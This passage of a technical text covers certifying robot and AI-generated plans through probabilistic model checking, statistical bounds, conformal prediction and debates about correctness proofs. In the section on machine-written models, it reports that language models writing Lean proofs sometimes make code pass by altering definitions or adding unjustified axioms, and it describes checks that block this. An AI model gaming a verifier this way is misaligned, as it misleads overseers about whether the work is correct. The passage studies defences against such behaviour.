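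But the calculation assumes that the six attempts fail independently. If one block in 10,000 is stuck to the table, all six attempts fail on it, and the true failure probability is at least one in 10,000. A thousand trials would probably not include such a block. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side, because the combined failure rate is small only if the programs don't fail together, and ordinary testing can't establish that.

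### Outcomes that nobody has seen

The guarantee of a strong cyclic plan depends on which outcomes are possible, but not on their exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a Clopper–Pearson interval can't prove that an outcome is impossible, however many trials go by without it. After a million pickups without losing the block, the interval still includes a small positive probability of losing it. If the true probability is positive and the robot can't recover a lost block, the plan does not succeed almost surely.

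*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) examines how much can be proved about a fixed policy from samples alone. It looks for a ranking function of the kind used earlier for infinite models, one that falls on average at every step before the goal. It proves that no method can find or check such a function with a chosen level of confidence if the number of samples depends only on that level and the numbers of states and actions. For example, if the only way out of a state has probability one in a million, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about three million samples from that state. Because this probability can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every model.

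Their three-state example proves the part about checking, but not quite the part about finding. The states lie in a line, so a learner can guess the ranks 2, 1 and 0, which are valid however rare the last step is. A different three-state example repairs the proof. Let A and B be states in which the agent nearly always stays put. In one model, A occasionally leads to B and B occasionally leads to the goal. In the other, B occasionally leads to A and A occasionally leads to the goal. The first model requires a higher rank for A, and the second requires a higher rank for B. Until the learner sees one of the rare steps, it can't tell which model is right, so in one of the two models it will be wrong at least half the time.

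The problem disappears if we know a minimum p_min for every probability that isn't zero. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the model, compute the expected number of steps to the goal from each state, and use these numbers as the ranking function. Let B be the largest of them and η the total error in the estimated probabilities. The function is also valid for the true model if

$$\eta < \frac{1}{B}$$

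because the error can change the average after one step by at most Bη, and the average falls by 1 in the estimated model. The number of samples needed to guarantee this in advance can be enormous. If p_min is 0.01 and the furthest state is five steps from the goal, the method asks for a total error of about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

In all seven test models, the ranking function was valid for the true model, even though the condition held in only four. But the true models were slightly altered versions of the estimated ones, so these tests don't show what happens when the data lack a possible outcome.

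### Learning by acting

The trials described so far took place before the robot had to do its job. A robot that learns its probabilities while it works faces a further difficulty, because its actions determine what data it gets, and some actions may lead to dead ends.

In the simplest case, a robot faces two buttons and doesn't know which one leads to the goal and which to a dead end. If it presses the left button with probability r, it succeeds with probability r if the left button is the right choice and 1 − r if it isn't, so in at least one of these cases its success probability is at most 1/2. It can't gather more data first, because it can only learn which button is which by pressing one, and that may lead to the dead end. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

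Most theorems about learning in MDPs assume that the agent cannot make an irreversible mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) names the two usual assumptions, that someone periodically resets the environment or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Both are reasonable for a gripper in a laboratory, where a person can put the block back, but not for a robot that may fall into a ditch on Mars.

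Another approach is to let the agent ask for advice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves that, with an adviser's help, an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible if the true environment is one of finitely many finite MDPs. The adviser only has to avoid irreversible mistakes and have some minimum chance of picking the best action.

Kosoy also shows by counterexample that such an adviser isn't always enough. The agent has three actions, *a*, *b* and *commit*, and earns nothing until it commits. If it commits at step t, it earns rewards during the next t steps, and after that nothing it does matters. The frequency of these rewards equals the fraction of steps before it committed on which the agent chose *a* in one world, or *b* in the other.

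A single wrong choice loses only about one step's reward, so an adviser that avoids serious mistakes may toss a coin between *a* and *b* in both worlds. The agent therefore sees the same rewards and advice in both worlds until it commits, and what it learns afterwards comes too late to use. The fractions of the possible reward that a policy earns in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so every policy earns at most half of what was possible in at least one of them. An adviser that only prevents disasters doesn't help here, because the harm comes from many small choices, none of which leads to a dead end by itself, and the agent can observe their effects only once they are irreversible.

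Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the agent with its adviser instead of with the best possible policy. Their agent asks for help when its current state is unlike those it has seen, and they assume that advice for one state is a good guide to similar ones. The average reward it loses relative to the adviser then tends to 0, and so does how often it asks for help, even with infinitely many states and no resets. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), shows under similar assumptions that the total chance of a catastrophe tends to 0, not just the average chance per step. These results describe the limit as the available time grows, so a user who needs a success probability of 0.9 next week can't get that guarantee from them.

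Caution can keep a learning agent from discovering better actions. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a safe action that teaches it nothing and an uncertain one that would reveal the true probabilities at once. An agent that always plans for a bad case will choose the safe action forever, even if the other action is much better. Planning for the worst case within a range is therefore a poor way to decide what to find out next, though it is a good way to decide whether a plan is acceptable.

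*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* separates the two decisions. It uses an interval MDP estimated from data to compute a *shield*, which restricts the actions the agent may take. With the chosen confidence, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety requirement in the true MDP, so the agent can try any of the remaining actions. Somebody still has to collect the first data without a shield, in a simulator or with a person ready to step in.

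## Checking plans written by language models and other learned planners

A plan's success probability depends only on the plan and the model, so a certificate that the gripper plan succeeds with probability 0.923 holds whether the plan came from a planner, a person or a lucky guess. This makes certificates useful for checking plans from *large language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write instructions, computer code and proofs. These programs often produce a good plan from a description in ordinary words, but they also make mistakes, and we have no proof in advance that the next plan will be free of them.

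Exact checking also makes it safe to try many plans. A plan chosen for its results on sample runs may just have been lucky, but an exact calculation has no sampling error. If 55 plans fail the check and the 56th passes, the proof for the 56th is as valid as if it had been tried first. An unreliable planner wastes time and may miss a plan that would pass, but the bound proved for an accepted plan still holds.

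### One rule list for many maps

Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply this idea to robots that work in many different buildings. A model checker can compute a policy for each new map, but this is slow, and the policy works only on that map. They therefore have a language model write one plan for a whole family of maps, and they check the plan on each map before the robot starts.

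In the main example, a robot starts in the top left corner of a square grid and has to visit three goals in order. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to either side with probability 0.15 each. A moving obstacle patrols a fixed cycle of squares. The robot has to reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, visit no goal too early with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

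The plan is a *rule list*, an ordered list of conditions and actions. The conditions use terms that the researchers defined by hand. For example, a move is "closer" if it brings the robot nearer to the next goal along a shortest path, and "risky" if the robot could slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal. The robot uses the first rule that allows at least one move. No rule refers to a particular square, so the same list applies to maps of any size.

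A rule may allow several moves, which makes the list a *permissive* policy. To check it, PRISM removes the actions the list forbids and computes the lowest success probability over all ways of making the remaining choices. If that probability meets the threshold, so does every policy that stays within the list, even one that uses memory or chooses at random.

Suppose the robot can see whether its gripper is wet. A list that always allows both drying and picking up has a lowest success probability of 0, because the robot could dry the gripper forever. If the list allows drying only while the gripper is wet, the robot still has a choice, but every policy within the list succeeds almost surely.

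Before the robot uses a list, the program *freezes* it by keeping only the first allowed move in a fixed order of preference. PRISM then computes a lower and an upper bound for each requirement by interval iteration, and the program accepts the list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold. If the threshold lies between the bounds, Storm determines whether the requirement is met, using exact fractions if necessary.

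### A list that narrowly fails

Arya and colleagues illustrate the process with a list that fails on a new map. The robot must reach the second goal before the third with probability at least 0.8, but the list achieves only 0.793. The program first checks the other lists in its library. None passes, so it prompts the language model for a new list that works on this map and on three of the maps for which the model wrote the old one. The new list achieves 0.822, so the program accepts it and adds it to the library.

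The language model usually needs several attempts, and after each failure it receives details of what went wrong. In one case, a list of rules avoided the moving obstacle on the way to the first goal with a probability of only 0.187. The feedback included a square where many runs failed, the rule that applied there and the chance of a collision after each possible move. The language model added "not risky" to that rule, which ruled out similarly risky moves on every map. After several rounds, another program tries small edits to the best lists. If no list passes, either the robot doesn't start or, where possible, a model checker computes a policy for that map alone.

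The 0.822 applies to one requirement, and PRISM checks each requirement separately. An accepted list meets all the thresholds, but a single run may still fail one of the conditions. The robot may collide with the obstacle with probability up to 0.3 on the way to each of the three goals, so by the union bound the thresholds guarantee only that a run has no collisions with probability at least 0.1. With the chance of missing a goal included, they guarantee nothing about how often the robot does everything right. A user who wants that guarantee needs another requirement with all the conditions inside one P operator.

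### How often the lists pass

Arya and colleagues generated lists from small maps and tested them on new ones of up to 20 × 20 squares. Some test maps had obstacles at random places, and others followed a pattern, such as rooms joined by doors. They compared the lists with policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, and with decision trees that a program learned from optimal policies for small maps. The table gives the share of test maps on which each kind of plan met every requirement:

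| Plan | Random maps | Maps with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees using the vocabulary | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees using raw coordinates | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The main result, about 90% compared with at most 77%, is for the lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5. These percentages are shares of test maps for which a suitable list was found, not success probabilities. Every test map has some policy that meets the requirements, so each miss is a failure to find a suitable list, and the check detects it before the robot moves.

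The check was necessary because the first list that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote met the requirements on only 50% of the random maps in its prompt and 37% of the patterned ones. With feedback, the model's lists passed on 91.3% of the random test maps, compared with 77.0% when it started afresh each time, with the same limit on attempts.

Much of the rule lists' advantage over the raw decision trees comes from their human-written vocabulary. On random maps, giving the trees the same vocabulary raised their result from 1.2% to 57.7%, closing more than half of the gap.

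Outside the grids, the lists by all three language models passed every test in a model of a Mars rover's resource controller. In Pac-Man games longer than 20 steps, however, no plan of any kind met the limit on the probability of being caught. That limit was very strict. For 50-step games, it was only 0.009 above the lowest probability any policy can achieve.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. On the grids, computing a new policy took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. But generating a list took a median of 808 seconds, longer than computing a policy for one map of any size tested. A list therefore saves time only if the robot reuses it enough, for example on about nine patterned maps of 10 × 10 squares or three of 14 × 14. In sequences of episodes that mixed both kinds of map, lists already in the library served about 85% to 95% of episodes.

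Arya and colleagues name several threats to these results. The guarantees assume that the model of each map is exact. Rounding in PRISM could put a bound on the wrong side of a threshold, though this hardly matters when a list achieves 0.822 against a threshold of 0.8. An error in translating the rules into PRISM's language would be more serious. They tested the translation on small models and compared PRISM's results with those of a second program, and the two sets of results agreed to within one part in a million. The benchmarks may also have been in the language models' training data, which could make the 90% unrepresentative of new problems but can't invalidate the proof for a list that passes.

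### Proofs for some problems and for all of them

Passing on the training maps doesn't prove that a list works elsewhere. In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues show how large the difference can be, using problems in which each action has only one possible outcome. A language model writes a general policy, and a program checks every run the policy allows on up to 100 training problems per domain. If the policy gets stuck or loops, the language model receives the location of the failure and revises the policy.

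In Driverlog, a domain about drivers, trucks and packages, the final policy had a proof for all 100 training problems and solved all 100 validation problems, but it solved only 60 of 100 larger test problems. Its rules could measure the distance from a set of drivers to a set of destinations but couldn't match each driver to the right destination. If one driver stood at another's destination, the distance could be zero even though both were in the wrong place. In 13 of the 15 domains, the policies solved every test problem, including those from planning competitions, but the evidence for each test problem is one successful run, not a proof that covers every run the policy allows.

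Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, go further and prove that a plan works on infinitely many problems. They use a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to write both a program that produces plans and a proof in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle. The theorem is that for every initial state and goal satisfying the user's constraints, the agent can carry out the program's plan and will reach the goal. They obtained valid proofs for 12 of 13 standard domains, in 9 to 54 minutes each. For Transport, the remaining domain, the program solved every problem in two competition test sets, but the language model couldn't find a proof.

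The constraints determine which problems the theorem covers. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate where he has to tighten some nuts, and each spanner works only once. The plan is to pick up every spanner on the way. The constraints must require at least as many spanners as nuts, because otherwise they would allow problems that no plan solves, and the theorem couldn't be proved. Trying to prove the theorem therefore exposes constraints that are too loose, but not ones that are too strict. If a user accidentally writes constraints that contradict each other, no problem satisfies them, and the theorem is true for every program, including one that always returns an empty plan. A simple precaution is to check that some typical problems satisfy the constraints.

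These domains have no chance outcomes. A similar theorem for the grids would have to cover infinitely many MDPs and exclude every map on which no policy reaches 0.8. Arya and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proving a result only for the map the robot is about to enter.

### Conformal prediction

Model checking requires a formal description of the task, which may not exist for an instruction such as "bring a drink to location C". *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) offers a statistical guarantee for such cases. In the paper's system, HERACLEs, a temporal logic formula gives the order of several sub-tasks, each written in plain language. A conventional planner picks the next sub-task, and a language model picks one action at a time from a fixed list, giving each action a score.

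These scores are not reliable probabilities, so Wang and colleagues calibrate them with *conformal prediction*:

1. They draw some scenarios at random, each with a mission and an environment, and write down the correct plan for each.
2. The language model scores the correct action at every step, and they record the lowest of these scores for each plan.
3. They choose a cutoff that most of the recorded scores exceed. With 20 scenarios and a target of 90%, it is the second lowest of the 20 scores.
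4. In a new scenario, the robot considers every action whose score is above the cutoff. If there is only one, the robot takes it. If there are several, the robot asks for help.

Suppose the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the other 20, and no two scores are equal. The lowest score for its correct plan is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It is above the cutoff in 19 of them, so with probability

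$$\frac{19}{21} \approx 0.905$$

every correct action is among those the robot considers. The robot then either takes the correct action or asks a person to choose it. This proves the 90% guarantee if people always choose correctly, the robot carries out every action without error, and each mission is possible.

In HERACLEs, the robot asks the conventional planner for a different sub-task before asking a person, which fits this proof less well. This step favours sub-tasks for which the language model seems certain, but the calibration plans involve no such selection, so the new scenario may no longer be comparable with the other 20.

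Success rates in the tests still met their targets. Without help, the older language models Llama 2-13b and Llama 3-8b produced correct plans in about 81% and 90% of 111 scenarios. With a target of 95%, their success rates rose to 97.2% and 98.1%, and the robot needed help at rates of 12% and 24%. KnowNo, an earlier method that gives the language model the whole mission in plain language, needed help at rates of 87% and 71% for the same target.

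### What each guarantee says about the next run

For the new map in Arya and colleagues' example, model checking supports the claim that, if the model is right, the robot will reach the second goal before the third with probability at least 0.822 each time it carries out this list. The conformal guarantee applies to the method that produces plans, which leads to a correct plan at least 90% of the time over random scenarios and random calibration data. Any particular plan may be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't give its probability of success.

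The average can also hide failure on a whole class of scenarios. In Wang and colleagues' tests, scenarios were easy with probability 0.2, medium with probability 0.1 and hard with probability 0.7. A system that failed in every medium scenario and succeeded in all others would meet a 90% success target. A user with a medium task would need calibration data from medium tasks alone.

Reusing the same calibration data adds another uncertainty. With 20 calibration scenarios and the second-lowest score as the cutoff, the chance that the correct plan's scores exceed the cutoff in fewer than 80% of future scenarios is

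$$20 \times 0.8^{19} \times 0.2 + 0.8^{20} \approx 0.07$$

Wang and colleagues note that the basic guarantee needs new calibration data for every new scenario, and mention a variant for fixed data.

We can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Suppose a method produces a correct plan in at least 90% of scenarios, and "correct" means the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.8 in its scenario. The robot then succeeds with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in a random scenario. But if we have a model of the current scenario, it is better to check each plan against it, because we can then reject the incorrect ones.

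### Policies inside neural networks

Reinforcement learning often stores a policy in a *neural network*, a large formula with thousands or millions of learned numbers. The policy can be checked even though nobody can read it off those numbers. If the model is finite and the agent's choice depends only on the current state, a program can list the reachable states, running the network in each one to get the action. The result is an ordinary Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2026) uses this approach with Storm to check policies for maintaining a network of bridges. The proof covers the network's own choices, as long as the deployed network returns the same actions as it did during the check.

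This works only if the program can list the reachable states, which is often impossible with several agents or continuous measurements. When it can't, we can check a simpler copy of the policy or compute bounds that cover everything the original might do.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study groups of five to seven drones that send each other messages while looking for targets. For each drone, they train a decision tree to imitate the neural network, translate the tree into PRISM's language and check it against 18 requirements. The trees meet 16 of the requirements, including all five on safety, and choose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases.

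That agreement is too low to transfer the proof. A run in their model can last 200 steps, and if disagreements were independent, a tree and its network would agree throughout such a run with probability only

$$0.979^{200} \approx 0.014$$

The figure of 97.9% doesn't show whether the disagreements are harmless. The union bound guarantees that one drone's tree and network differ by at most one percentage point on any requirement over 200 steps only if they disagree in at most one decision in 20,000. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the original networks and found that the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful statistical evidence about the networks, but not a proof.

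Their model also estimates how nearby drones behave. They say the resulting error is at most 0.08 percentage points for each pair of drones, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones, and write that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But the computed collision probability is 0.41%, so adding 1.68 points gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit. The simulated collision rate of 0.38% suggests that the actual error is much smaller, but their worst-case argument fails.

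Bounds can give a valid result even when the model being checked is not an exact copy of the network. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes an earlier tool, MOSAIC, that represents a neural controller and its surroundings as an MDP or interval MDP. If the intervals cover everything the network can do, the lowest success probability in the model is a valid lower bound for the network itself. The bound may be too low to be useful, since one interval may have to cover many different situations.

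The same paper studies networks that produce a sequence one item at a time, as language models do. Its method follows the possible sequences and leaves out unlikely branches. If the omitted branches have a total probability of 0.01, counting them all as failures lowers the calculated success probability by at most 0.01. The result is still a valid lower bound, but the omitted probability may add up over long sequences.

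Other programs prove facts about a single use of a network, for example that a small change in its input doesn't change the chosen action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates these stepwise methods from those that cover several steps. A stepwise proof can rule out a particular bad action, but to calculate a probability of success we also need a model of what happens after each action.

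### When a machine also writes the model

In all these examples except HERACLEs, the check compares a plan with a model and a requirement that come from elsewhere. A language model can write those too. Arya and colleagues cite 2026 work by Saccon and colleagues in which a language model writes the MDP and a model checker computes the policy. Other systems translate a user's instructions into temporal logic, and Wang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the translation is correct.

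If a language model writes the MDP, the check proves only that the plan meets the requirement in that MDP. Suppose a route on the grid includes three moves, each of which can slip into the moving obstacle with probability 0.15. The robot avoids a collision with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.614, which is below the threshold of 0.7. If the language model writes 0.1 instead of 0.15, the check gives 0.9³ = 0.729 and accepts the route.

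Searching for a plan that passes can make such errors more common among accepted plans. Suppose 5% of the models that a language model writes leave out a hazard. A planner finds an acceptable plan in all of those, but in only half of the correct models, because avoiding the hazard is hard. The share of accepted plans that rely on a wrong model is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 9.5\%$$

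or nearly twice the original error rate. Someone who measures how often a language model writes a wrong MDP should therefore also measure the error rate among the MDPs for which a plan passed.

A language model that can change the requirement may also make its own task easier. Stein and colleagues report that language models writing Lean proofs sometimes make the code pass without proving the intended theorem, for instance by changing a definition or adding an unjustified axiom. Their program therefore requires the exact original wording of the theorem, rejects code that changes how Lean reads later lines, allows only the standard axioms, and rechecks the finished proof from scratch. A conventional program, not the language model, translates the planning problem into Lean. Similarly, the person or program that writes a probabilistic plan should not be able to edit the model of the planning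 problem, the requirement or the checker.

It doesn't help if the model and the requirement were wrong from the start. To test the requirement, a person can write down a few runs that are clearly acceptable and a few that are clearly not, and see whether the formula classifies them correctly. The person can also check a plan known to be bad, such as driving straight through the patrol path. If it passes, the model or the requirement is wrong. These tests can't prove that a machine-written model is right, but they take little effort and can catch a missing hazard. Estimating the most important probabilities from data, as in the previous section, would catch the 0.1 that should have been 0.15.

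## What the proof says about the agent's behaviour in the world

A plan that has passed all the checks described so far comes with a theorem about a model. For a model M, a plan π and a condition ψ on runs, the theorem is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M,\pi}(\psi) \ge p$$

and it has no "if" in it. A user who wants to know about the robot on the factory floor needs a different statement, which has two. *If* M describes the robot and its surroundings correctly, and *if* the robot carries out π, then it will meet ψ with probability at least p.

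In *Turning an Action Formalism Into a Planner*, Hertzberg and Thiébaux (1994) call a plan correct only if the agent can carry it out and reach the goal "in every domain correctly modeled by the formalism". A plan that meets this definition can still fail in a domain that the planner models incorrectly.

If one of the conditions is false, the conclusion may still be true, since the real gripper may be better than the modelled one, but the user no longer has a reason to believe it. A user who is unsure about the conditions can include that doubt in the calculation. Someone who is 98% confident that both are true, and has a proof for p = 0.9975, should be at least 0.98 × 0.9975 ≈ 97.8% confident of success. A better plan with p = 0.9999 raises this only to about 98.0%, so it then makes more sense to check the model than to improve the plan.

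### How the conditions can fail

The model may leave out an outcome. In Hertzberg and Thiébaux's example, a robot moves a cup from a table to the floor, and the cup ends up either upright or tipped forward. They admit that this models failure very generously, because a real failure might damage the cup or the robot. Suppose we add an action that always sets a tipped cup upright. The plan "move the cup, and set it upright if it has tipped" then reaches the goal in every run of the model, but if one cup in 50 breaks on the way down, the true success probability is 0.98.

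The probabilities may change after someone measures them. If the gripper's pads wear down and its success rate, initially 0.95, falls by 0.001 a week, a single pickup will drop below a threshold of 0.9 after 50 weeks. The gripper doesn't suddenly fail at that point, and the certificate still passes every check.

A label in the model may not mean what the user thinks, even when the formula expresses what the user wants. Suppose the formula is "eventually holding", and the robot's software sets "holding" to true whenever the fingers stop before they close completely. A loose glove between the fingers would stop them just as a block would, so the robot can reach its goal state with a glove.

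Finally, the robot may carry out a different plan from the one in the proof. The plan that dries the gripper first succeeds with probability 0.923. If a technician switches off the dryer to save time, the robot attempts the pickup without drying the gripper, which succeeds with probability 0.815. Both probabilities are correct for their plans, but the proof covers only the plan that includes drying.

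### Blocks glued to the table

The most deceptive failures leave every measured number correct. Suppose the gripper is dry and someone tests it on 10,000 blocks, one pickup each, and finds that 5% of the pickups fail. In the usual model, a failed pickup changes nothing, so the second attempt starts from the same state as the first and has the same chance of success. Two attempts then succeed with probability

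$$1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$$

But if every failure in the test involved a block glued to the table, a second attempt on those blocks would fail too. The true probability of success would stay at 0.95, however many attempts the plan allows.

The model's Markov assumption is wrong. A failed pickup is evidence that the block is glued, so the history of attempts helps predict whether the next one will succeed, but the state doesn't record that history.

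In practice there might be a few glued blocks and some ordinary slips as well. Let g be the share of glued blocks and q the chance of a slip on a loose one. Then n attempts all fail with probability g + (1 − g)qⁿ. The table compares three cases in which one attempt fails 5% of the time:

| Share of blocks glued | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts | Ten attempts | Second attempt succeeds after a failed first |
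|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.9975 | almost 1 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Making a second attempt on each block that failed would quickly distinguish the three cases, whereas testing a million blocks once each would only give a more precise estimate of 0.95. If the usual model is right, the chance that three second attempts all fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The tester needs about 60 blocks, on average, to get three failed first attempts. The test is easy to run, but somebody has to suspect that the failures might repeat to think of running it.

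The looping plan "pick up until you hold the block" is affected most, like the earlier plan of turning the key in a car with a dead battery. If 5% of blocks are glued down, the pickup plan succeeds with probability 0.95 instead of 1.

One repair is to add to the state whether the block is glued. The robot can't see the glue, so the model becomes a POMDP. If 1% of blocks are glued, the probability that this one is glued rises to 0.2 after one failure and to about 0.86 after two, so the robot should probably try another block or call someone.

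The other repair is to prove a weaker claim. The probability that both attempts fail is at most the probability that the first fails, whether or not the attempts are independent. So two attempts succeed with probability at least 0.95, as long as the second does no harm. This bound holds for all three rows of the table.

### What 0.923 means for a single run

Suppose the conditions are true and the robot is about to carry out the drying plan once. The run will either succeed or fail, and philosophers disagree about what 0.923 refers to in a single case.

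On the *frequency* view, the probability of success is the share of successes in a long series of similar runs. A single run has no probability of its own, and it belongs to many such series. If 5% of blocks are glued and the gripper never slips, pickups succeed 95% of the time across all blocks, 100% across loose blocks and 0% across glued blocks. The block in front of the robot belongs to the series of all blocks and to either the loose or the glued series.

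On the *propensity* view, a probability is a physical tendency of a particular set-up, much as fragility is a tendency of a glass, so a single run can have a probability. But in the example with glue, that probability is 0 or 1 for every block, and 0.95 isn't the tendency of any of them. Reading a proof this way therefore requires the stronger condition that all the situations the model treats as one state have the same tendencies.

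The third view is that a probability is a *degree of belief*. On this view, the theorem gives the confidence a person should have if they accept the model and know nothing else relevant. Someone who hasn't noticed that a block is glued can reasonably be 95% confident that the plan will succeed.

The proof holds equally under all three views, because it only adds and multiplies probabilities, which each view allows. The choice of view affects which evidence supports the model. A factory manager with a thousand blocks to move each day only needs the frequency, but a surgeon with one patient has to ask whether anything about this patient makes the usual frequency misleading.

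### A proof from the agent's own beliefs

A robot that plans with its own degrees of belief can prove that anyone with those beliefs should have at least a certain level of confidence that its plan will succeed.

If a robot's model treats pickups as independent and leaves out glue, the robot will prove that two attempts succeed with probability 0.9975. The proof is valid, but if 5% of blocks are glued, the robot fails on one block in 20 instead of one in 400. More computing time doesn't help, because the robot would only derive more consequences of the same beliefs. The same limitation applies to the earlier result that an agent which stops only when it is 99% confident will be right at least 99% of the time. That result assumes that the agent calculates its beliefs from a model that is true of the world.

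To test the robot's beliefs, an engineer has to compare them with what happens, for example by collecting all the runs in which it was about 99.75% confident and counting how many succeeded. The proof is still useful because it can expose beliefs that contradict each other, without anyone having to watch the robot. A robot has made a mistake if it is 95% confident in each of two independent attempts but only 90% confident that at least one will work.

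### The moon over Greenland

Computer scientists were debating what a proof of correctness can establish about the world before BURIDAN existed. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers hadn't thought of the moon and so would have left it out of the specification too.

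Smith distinguishes the relationship between a program and a model from the relationship between the model and the world. A correctness proof concerns only the first, since it compares a program with a specification and both use the terms of the model. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

He gives an example in which even the specification is wrong. Someone wants a program that factors a number C and specifies that it should return A and B with A × B = C. The program is proved to meet this specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the specification is then changed to rule out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

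Smith also didn't think simulation could replace experience. A simulation is built from a model, so it can't show that the model leaves out the moon. But a computer acts on the real world, including everything its designers ignored. He wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

Fetzer (1988) made a related argument in *Program Verification* that caused a much bigger controversy. He said that we can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is part of a causal process, so we can learn how it behaves only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

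Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the replies to Fetzer. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) answered that verification aims at accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty. They said that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the Boolean function it implements, but the difference is too small to matter, and that if such differences made mathematical models useless, physical science would be impossible. Dobson and Randell regarded a proof as evidence that a program will work, not as an explanation of why it works. They agreed with Fetzer that testing or use can refute the hypothesis "this program will execute correctly" but nothing can prove it.

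Fetzer's critics weren't quite fair when they accused him of attacking a position nobody held. Barwise quotes Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle "be found out from the text of the program itself". Barwise himself thought that every application of mathematics depends on a conditional whose "if" part we usually can't prove, and that program verification is no worse off than the rest. The error to avoid is forgetting that a model and the thing it describes are different, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether.

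### Which of these arguments apply to probabilistic plans

Fetzer's distinction applies here, but it is a weaker objection and doesn't show that the proof is worthless. A proof that a plan succeeds with probability 0.923 doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed, and a user can allow for doubt about the model by lowering the figure, as in the calculation with 98%.

The reply about logic gates applies poorly to plans for robots, because engineers design gates to behave like Boolean functions and throw away the ones that don't, while nobody designs tables and blocks so that the outcomes of pickups are independent. Barwise himself thought that models of computers were better than most, so a defence of program proofs doesn't automatically cover robot plans.

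Barwise also suggested that if our assumptions are close to the truth and the world is continuous enough, our conclusions will be close to the truth too. This is correct for short plans. If the model misplaces at most ε of the probability at each step, whatever has happened before, the success probability of an n-step plan is wrong by at most nε. But it can fail for plans with no time limit. Take the walker from earlier, now 100 steps from home. If each step leads towards home with probability 0.5, the walker gets home almost surely. If the true figure is 0.49, the probability is

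$$\left(\frac{0.49}{0.51}\right)^{100} \approx 0.018$$

so an error of one percentage point turns near-certain success into near-certain failure.

Smith's claim that there is no theory of how models relate to the world is too strong for models with probabilities, because statistics connects those probabilities to repeated trials. But statistical bounds also depend on assumptions about the world, such as that the trials are independent, and the glued blocks show that a model can be wrong even when a probability in it has been measured well. Smith was right about this and about simulation.

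A designer who expects surprises can allow for them in the model without knowing what they are. Suppose we give every action an extra outcome, "anything else", with probability 0.01, and count it as a failure. The two-action drying plan then succeeds with probability 0.923 × 0.99² ≈ 0.905, which is still above 0.9. The 0.01 is a guess, but anyone who reads the model can see it and dispute it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

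The dispute returned in 2024, when Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of AI systems that could do serious harm should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, because testing can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

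The guarantee would need three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves a bound on the probability of violating the specification. These are the model, the requirement and the model checker under other names. PCTL is one of the specification languages the paper suggests.

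Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, level 0 means having none. The next levels progress from opaque simulators learned from data to models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. A proven upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, so the certificates for MDPs already reach that level on models of moderate size.

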